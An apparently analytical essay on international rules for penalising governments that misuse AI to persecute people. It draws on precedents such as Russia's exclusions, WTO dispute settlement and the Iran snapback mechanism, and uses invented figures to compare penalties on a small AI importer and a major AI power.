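In *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, Burmester and von Borzyskowski compare more than 90 organisations in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025. They find that members' preferences and the organisation's authority together explain when and how organisations excluded Russia. This fits the African and American record, in which a trigger and a voting rule helped little unless enough governments wanted to act.

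Strong states had sometimes lost their seats before. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for invading Finland, and *Outcasting the Aggressor* places this precedent alongside the exclusions of 2022. Finland still had to give up territory the following March. No international organisation suspended the United States or Britain after they invaded Iraq in 2003, although the UN's secretary-general later called the war illegal. The cases differ, since Russia annexed the land it took, while the United States and Britain relied on a disputed reading of earlier Security Council resolutions. But the United States has a much larger economy than Russia, and it was the main ally of many of the governments that would have had to vote on a suspension.

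Power therefore makes punishment less likely, but not impossible. Russia lost seats where the violation was undeniable, a majority could decide, and excluding it did little harm to the other members. Misuse of AI inside a powerful country would seldom be undeniable. Satellite images and journalists' reports showed Russian tanks crossing the border, but they would not show a police force using a model to rank its critics.

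### Whether selective enforcement is better than none

Governments that cannot punish a powerful offender must still decide whether to punish weaker ones. One reason to do so is to help the victims. A journalist imprisoned in a small country gains nothing if foreign governments refuse to help her because they could not help a journalist in a large one. Writing about the death penalty in 1986, the jurisprudence professor Ernest van den Haag argued that guilt is personal, so a murderer does not deserve a lighter sentence because another murderer escaped. By the same reasoning, a junta that has detained thousands of people cannot call its punishment unjust merely because a superpower has done the same and gone unpunished.

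Partial enforcement can also deter the governments it reaches. Far more countries import AI than produce frontier models, so a rule that worked only against importers would still protect many people. The rule might later extend to stronger states. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war, while the Soviet Union, which had invaded Finland and Poland, supplied two of its judges. The trial was selective, but later courts and governments have used its principles against many other people.

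The reply is that a rule loses its authority when only the weak have to obey it. The international lawyer Thomas Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990) that states comply with rules partly because they see them as legitimate, and that treating like cases alike is one source of legitimacy. International organisations have few ways to secure compliance without it. If Mertens is right that legitimacy discourages countersanctions, selective enforcement also makes it easier for a target to retaliate when other countries regard the penalty as hypocritical.

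Until January 2016, every full investigation the International Criminal Court had opened was in an African country, and African leaders accused it of bias. In 2017 an African Union summit adopted a non-binding strategy for leaving the court together. South Africa and The Gambia had given notice to leave but withdrew their notices, and Burundi left that October. In September 2025 the juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced their withdrawal, calling the court an instrument of neocolonial repression.

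The accusation of bias was partly unfair. Several African governments had asked the court to investigate crimes in their own countries, and there were real victims in all of them. Burundi left while the court's prosecutor was examining killings by its security forces, so its government had an obvious motive for leaving besides concern about bias. But the pattern of cases made the accusation easy to believe, and leaders with something to hide used it. Selective enforcement can therefore weaken a rule even if every case is sound.

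The reason for sparing a state also matters. A coalition that investigates a powerful offender and publishes its findings has applied the same standard as far as it could, even if it fails to secure a penalty, but one that never investigates its strongest member has adopted a different rule for that member. The damage is greater if the strongest member also decides whom to punish. If an American government cut off a small country's AI to punish it for mass surveillance, while refusing all scrutiny of its own agencies, the penalty would be another tool of foreign policy, and other governments would reasonably treat it as one.

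Most selective systems of justice reach some of the worst offenders, but exempting the countries with the strongest AI models would spare those able to do the most harm. It could even make them more dangerous by letting them decide which other governments may use advanced AI. Punishing a small state that uses AI to persecute its people is still worthwhile if the facts are clear and the penalty is likely to help the victims. But even many such cases would not be progress against the gravest risk, which is that a government with the best AI uses it to escape every check on its power.

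## Rules that could treat strong and weak offenders alike

Power protects a government in several ways, so no single rule would make a strong offender as easy to punish as a weak one. Voting rules can stop an offender and its friends from blocking a decision, but they do not make it easier to carry out the decision or get evidence. Equal treatment means using the same procedure for both offenders and setting a penalty that outweighs what each gained. The penalties need not be identical, because a $5 billion loss could cripple a small country and make little difference to a large one.

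### Voting on an accused government

An accused government should be able to defend itself but not vote on its own case. The EU's Article 7 and Mercosur's democracy clause already work this way. But the accused government's allies can still vote, and Poland and Hungary promised to block sanctions against each other. A stricter rule would also take the vote away from any government that investigators had found responsible for the same kind of violation. It should apply only after the finding is published, or governments would accuse each other's allies just to take away their votes.

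Decisions should also need only a qualified majority. The method of counting matters: Russia's suspension from the UN Human Rights Council passed because abstentions did not count. For AI, two-thirds of the votes cast for or against would be a reasonable threshold, with a minimum turnout so that a few states could not decide alone. Each state should have one vote, because weighting votes by wealth or population would give the strongest potential offenders more votes.

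A secret ballot would protect small states from threats like the one Russia made before the General Assembly voted to suspend it from the Human Rights Council. That vote was recorded, although the Assembly elects the Council's members by secret ballot. A secret ballot would also prevent citizens from finding out how their own government voted, but that loss is probably worth accepting when a small country must judge the supplier of its AI.

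Better voting rules may change less than reformers hope. Schneider (2011), in *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, argues that political and economic leverage matters more than formal rules in routine EU bargaining over who gets what. An AI power could similarly offer cheap models to undecided governments before a vote. Under majority rule it would have to win over many governments instead of one, which would be harder but still possible.

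### Decisions that stand unless everyone objects

The WTO went further in 1995 by reversing the voting rule. Under the earlier system, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. Now the WTO adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same rule applies to setting up a panel of judges and authorising retaliation. Governments afraid of the losing side can therefore let a decision pass by staying silent, without supporting it in public.

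This helped Canada and Mexico in a dispute over American rules that required meat labels to show the country of origin. In 2015 the WTO authorised them to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions, and that December Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork. Mertens points out that the United States did not retaliate, even though its economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined. Unlike Antigua, Canada and Mexico bought enough American goods for the threat of sanctions to matter.

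However, appointing appeal judges still required everyone's consent, so the United States was able to paralyse the appeals body by withholding its own. Losing governments could then block rulings by appealing. American officials complained that the judges missed their deadlines and created obligations that members had never accepted. They were right about many of the deadlines, but blocking every appointment disabled the system for everyone.

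An AI tribunal could avoid this by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive and choosing replacements by lot from a list agreed in advance. If the tribunal did not decide an appeal within six months, the original ruling would become final. These rules would keep the tribunal working, though a powerful member that disliked its rulings could still leave.

### The Iran deal's snapback

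The UN Security Council has also reversed a vote, in a case where its permanent members could otherwise have used their vetoes. In July 2015 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme and allowed for the lifting of UN sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). If Iran broke the deal, the sanctions could return through a procedure known as snapback:

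1. A government that is party to the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it does not, the old sanctions return.

Normally, a permanent member of the UN Security Council friendly to Iran could have vetoed new sanctions. Under snapback, any permanent member could veto continued sanctions relief, and no member could veto the return of the sanctions.

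Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. The Council rejected a resolution to continue the sanctions relief on 19 September, and a week later it voted down a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported. Neither proposal came close to the nine votes it needed, so no one had to use a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

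China and Russia do not accept that snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, Russia argues that the three European governments lost the right to use snapback by violating the nuclear deal. France denies any violation. China blames the United States, which left the deal in 2018. China and Russia also say that the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Iran repeated the argument about expiry in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

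The European governments have the better argument on timing, because the 30 days ended three weeks before the expiry date. It is harder to judge whether they had kept their side of the deal, since in 2023 they kept some sanctions that it required them to lift, citing Iran's violations. But they had stayed in the deal, whereas the United States had left it before trying to use snapback in 2020, an attempt that most of the Council rejected. The resolution named no court or arbitrator to settle such a dispute.

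Snapback also did not protect the monitoring of the sanctions. The committee that oversees them decides by consensus, and China and Russia blocked its draft report and opposed updates to the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute also prevented the Council from choosing the heads of its other committees. On 17 September 2026, China and Russia vetoed a new mandate for the panel of experts that would have monitored the sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported the mandate. They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The United States now wants an independent panel outside the Council's control, according to The National's *US pushes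 for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

Under a snapback rule for AI, the AI powers could agree on penalties in advance, suspend them at once, and let them return after a violation. An arbitrator would need to decide whether a government had started the procedure lawfully. The monitors' mandate and budget should also continue by default. It would be difficult to get the United States and China to accept such a rule. Iran accepted snapback in exchange for relief from sanctions it was already under, and they would want something in return too. The most attractive offer to each might be that the same rule would bind the other.

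### Findings that start a measure automatically

Governments could let an independent finding start a mild measure without a first vote. The UN Charter has a similar rule for unpaid dues. Under Article 19, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its debt equals its contributions for the previous two years, unless the Assembly decides that the member could not help falling behind. Several poor countries have lost their votes under this rule. In 1999 the United States came close to the limit and paid enough to keep its vote.

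But the rule failed against the Soviet Union. By 1964 the Soviet government had refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it opposed, and its debt had passed the limit. It threatened to leave the UN if it lost its vote. The Assembly avoided enforcing Article 19 by conducting almost a whole session without formal votes, and the United States stopped insisting on the penalty in 1965. Even an automatic penalty for something as simple as an unpaid bill depended on other governments being willing to apply it.

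The first measure against a government that misuses AI should be one that other governments could apply without much sacrifice. After a finding of persecution, members might stop new sales to the responsible agency for 90 days and suspend the government from the regime's committees. They would need a vote to impose anything harsher, and could end the first measure early by a two-thirds majority.

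This would give the investigators a lot of power, and governments would try to control who was appointed. Appointing them for a single long term would make them less dependent on the governments that chose them. The rules could also require them to publish their evidence and any dissenting opinion. They would still make some mistakes, which is another reason to make the first measure short and reversible.

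### Sharing the cost of retaliation

A country under sanctions can choose which of the sanctioning countries to retaliate against, and will often choose the one least able to bear it. A common fund could compensate that country. After the UN imposed an embargo on Iraq in 1990, some twenty countries invoked Article 50 of the UN Charter to ask for help with their losses, but the article gives them only a right to consult the Security Council. Egypt, Turkey and Jordan received substantial aid mainly because wealthy governments organised it separately. An AI regime should have a fund in place before a crisis starts.

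Compensation spreads the damage without reducing it. In the earlier example, an AI power's retaliation costs the senders $25 billion in total, or $1.25 billion each if 20 of them share it equally. But stopping the misuse is worth only $10 billion to them together, or $0.5 billion each, so they would still have no financial reason to act. The fund would help more against a medium-sized offender, where the senders would gain as a group but one exposed member would lose. It could discourage reckless sanctions by covering only measures that the regime had approved and leaving each sender to bear a small part of its losses.

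Joint retaliation is meant to prevent the damage. In 2021 China blocked much of Lithuania's trade after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. Partly in response, the EU adopted its Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023, which allows the whole Union to respond to economic pressure on one member. Member governments decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. A member that depends on trade with the offender may still argue for a weak response, but the offender would have to consider retaliation from a market of about 450 million people instead of Lithuania's three million.

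Another solution, which Mexico proposed to the WTO in 2002, is to let a country sell a right to retaliate that it cannot use. Antigua could have sold its right to a country that imported more from the United States. But the buyer might only want an excuse to protect its own industries, or might fear American retaliation. The economists Kyle Bagwell, Petros Mavroidis and Robert Staiger therefore examined auctions in which the offender could also bid. If the offender won, the victim would receive money and nobody would need to restrict trade. WTO members never adopted the idea.

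A treaty on AI could let a country hit by a cyberattack give a larger ally its right to respond. A small country could do this if an AI power disabled its electrical grid, for example. General international law may not allow such transfers, but members could consent to them when they joined the treaty.

### Approval before sanctions begin

Mertens also estimated how far the risk of countersanctions falls when an international organisation backs the original sanctions. The study counted a countersanction whenever the target sanctioned the sender within a year. Its data, which end in 2005, include 494 episodes in which the sender was weaker than the target, 161 of them against the United States. The statistical model gives these chances of countersanctions:

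| Sender | Without an organisation's support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Economy more than 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Economy less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Approval of sanctions by an international organisation is associated with an average drop of 3.8 percentage points in the likelihood of countersanctions. The drop is more than ten points for a weak sender and almost zero for a very strong one, which few targets dare to punish anyway. When Mertens looked at 14 organisations separately, support from 11 of them was associated with fewer countersanctions.

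The evidence is encouraging but limited. The main sample contains only 73 countersanctions, and some may be unrelated to the original dispute. Organisations may also prefer to support sanctions that are unlikely to provoke retaliation, though Mertens got a similar result in a separate model that allowed for this. In another test that followed the same pairs of countries over time, support still gave weak senders extra protection, but its general effect was no longer statistically significant. The data end long before frontier AI gave a few countries new ways to retaliate.

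Sanctions can be unjust even when they have international approval. When Canada criticised the detention of human rights activists in Saudi Arabia in 2018, the Saudi government froze new trade and expelled Canada's ambassador. Two regional organisations supported the Saudi measures, and Canada, with the larger economy, did not retaliate. An AI regime should therefore base its approval on a published independent finding as well as on the number of governments that support the sanctions. Seeking approval also takes time, so the automatic first measure should begin while governments negotiate over the rest.

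### Deposits and larger penalties for larger powers

A deposit would make a penalty easier to collect. Each AI power would place money with a neutral institution when it joined the agreement, and a finding of serious misuse would transfer some of it to the victims. No other government would have to give up trade to impose this penalty. The United States and Iran set up a similar fund in 1981, after the hostage crisis. They put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into an account in the Netherlands to pay American claimants who won their cases before a special tribunal. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million.

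American claimants eventually received more than $2 billion, though Iran stopped refilling the account in the 1990s. A deposit is therefore safest if the member pays it in full at the start. But Iran accepted the arrangement because the United States already held Iranian money and would release most of the rest. An AI power would not be under that kind of pressure to pay.

A powerful government might more readily accept a commitment made in advance, such as a law requiring its AI companies to stop serving any agency that investigators had found responsible for persecution. Anyone plotting to misuse AI could repeal or ignore the law, but they would have to do so openly, and the repeal could itself trigger an investigation.

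Penalties should also grow with the offender's capacity. When the EU's Court of Justice fines a government, it already considers the size of the country's economy, along with the seriousness and length of the violation. For AI violations, national income would be a better measure of capacity than computing power, because a government could hide data centres to reduce its fine. Larger fines and deposits are a better way to scale a penalty than a larger trade ban, because they cost the other members little.

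### Civilians, appeals and the way back

In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions. AI sanctions could similarly exempt civilian services, letting hospitals, schools and emergency services keep their models and computing power. The police might try to use a hospital's account, so suppliers should check exempt accounts for unusual use and close only the misused ones. Exemptions would weaken the pressure on the government but also lower the cost to countries whose companies serve the exempt customers.

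Appeals matter most to weak governments and individuals, because strong states can often negotiate privately. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The court found that he had not had a proper chance to answer the evidence. The UN then appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases. Since 2011, a name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. The reversed vote can therefore protect the accused as well as make punishment easier. To prevent delays like those at the WTO, penalties should remain in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends them.

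Members should publish the conditions for restoring access on the day the penalty begins. The ministry that used AI to choose whom to arrest, for example, might also have to delete its rankings and allow repeated visits by investigators. Members could restore access in stages, with the penalty returning automatically if the government resumed the practice. If members later discover that they left out something important, they should need the original majority and published reasons to change the conditions. Otherwise a strong government could negotiate easier terms, as Egypt did with the African Union in 2014.

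### Why strong states may refuse to join

The states that these rules should restrain are also the most able to stay outside them. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that founding treaties are more likely to contain vetoes or exit clauses when the founders differ greatly in power. Vetoes and exit clauses partly substitute for each other. Exit clauses appear in 41 per cent of treaties that require unanimity, which gives every member a veto, compared with 57 per cent of those with majority voting and 77 per cent of those that give some members more votes than others.

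Most of these safeguards were meant to protect weak states. When governments designed the International Monetary Fund in 1944, small countries accepted weighted votes partly because they could leave. But *Insuring the weak*, a paper by the same three researchers, notes that a materially strong state can also be in a weak position if it expects the others to outvote it. An AI power would expect to be outvoted under the rules proposed here, so it would probably demand a veto or an easy way to withdraw.

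Their model shows how an exit right limits a penalty. Let θ be what a member gains from belonging, and x the harm that a majority decision does to it. If the member can leave freely, it will stay only while

θ − x ≥ 0

The majority must therefore keep x no higher than θ if it wants the member to remain. Daßler and his colleagues suggest special exit penalties for powerful members. If leaving costs F, perhaps because the member forfeits its deposit, the condition becomes

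x ≤ θ + F

The regime can then impose a larger penalty without causing the member to leave. But a high F makes joining less attractive, particularly to a government that expects to break the rules.

Skilled investigators may also discourage countries from joining. In a formal model by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith of New York University, all countries are willing to join an organisation only if its permanent staff are not "too good" at their job. The result is theoretical and not about AI, but the problem is plausible. A government that could tolerate an occasional critical report might refuse to join a regime that could uncover its military secrets.

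Governments sometimes accept limits on themselves. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found that in negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights, new democracies were the main supporters of binding enforcement, because they wanted to stop future rulers from destroying democracy. Britain, a much older democracy, resisted it. A government that fears its successors might join an AI regime for the same reason, and a serious attempt at an AI-enabled coup could make others more willing. Rivalry is another motive, since the United States and China might each accept inspections in exchange for the right to inspect the other.

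### A universal regime or a strict coalition

A regime meant to include every country could probably impose only weak penalties, such as a published finding and the loss of committee seats. Still, victims everywhere could complain, and an AI power would at least have to answer questions. A coalition of willing states could agree on deposits, market bans and cuts in supply. But it might include few of the most dangerous potential offenders, and those it punished could dismiss it as a club of rivals.

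A coalition can grow if outsiders lose something by staying out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every UN member eventually ratified it. It helped that rich countries paid poorer ones to switch and that companies found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, but a government that wants to use AI to stay in power has no such substitute.

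The better approach would combine a broad organisation with a smaller coalition. The organisation would investigate complaints and publish findings under the same standard for all its members. The coalition would commit to act on those findings, including findings against its own members. This would separate the judgement from the interests of the countries imposing the penalty. A state could also accept investigations before it accepted penalties, though it might never accept the penalties. Even then, a published finding against an AI power would be more useful than a strict treaty that the power had never signed.

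### The same violation by two governments

Suppose police in two countries use a frontier model to pick out 500 protest organisers and detain them without trial. One country imports its AI, while the other is an AI power that hosts frontier developers. Both have joined a regime with the following package:

- Independent investigators can request suppliers' records and interview former detainees.
- A finding automatically takes the offender's deposit and stops new sales to the police for 90 days.
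- Two-thirds of the members voting, without the accused, can then impose wider measures.
- The senders share their losses and retaliate together, while hospitals and other civilian services keep their access.
- The offender can appeal and knows the conditions for return.

The importer's police rent computing power from a foreign company, which gives its logs to the investigators. The automatic measure blocks the police's next order, and most members vote to extend the measure. The AI power, however, orders its developers to say nothing. Former detainees there give evidence, but the investigators may be unable to connect their arrests to the model. Even if they can, a ban on foreign sales does little because the AI power's police buy from a domestic company.

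The deposit adds a term to the earlier model of the expected penalty:

E = a × (D + d × L)

Here D is the deposit that the government loses automatically after proof, and the other terms mean the same as before. All the figures are again invented:

| | Importer before | Importer after | AI power before | AI power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of proof (a) | 70% | 80% | 25% | 35% |
| Deposit lost (D) | None | $1bn | None | $20bn |
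| Chance of wider measures (d) | 70% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Loss from wider measures (L) | $24bn | $18bn | $60bn | $45bn |
| Expected penalty (E) | $11.8bn | $12.3bn | $3bn | $11.7bn |
| Gain from misuse | $8bn | $8bn | $40bn | $40bn |
| Senders' benefit | $5bn | $5bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Senders' cost, including retaliation | $1.5bn | $1bn | $40bn | $22bn |

Exempting civilian services cuts the losses from wider measures by a quarter. The importer's expected penalty hardly changes, while the AI power's almost quadruples. The two governments now expect nearly the same penalty in dollars, but the AI power gains five times as much from misuse. Its expected penalty rises from 8 to 29 per cent of that gain, so it would still misuse AI.

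Most of the improvement comes from the deposit, without which the AI power's expected penalty would be only $4.7 billion. The new voting rules prevent a friendly government from vetoing wider measures, and the fund protects the most exposed senders. But the senders would still lose $22 billion to gain $10 billion, so the chance of wider measures rises only to 30 per cent.

The deposit would have to exceed about $101 billion to deter the AI power. If better access to evidence let investigators prove its violations 70 per cent of the time, about $44 billion would be enough. But the power might refuse both the access and the deposit. Outside the regime, the chance of proof would return to 25 per cent and the power would have no deposit to lose, so its expected penalty would be about $3.4 billion, hardly more than before the reforms.
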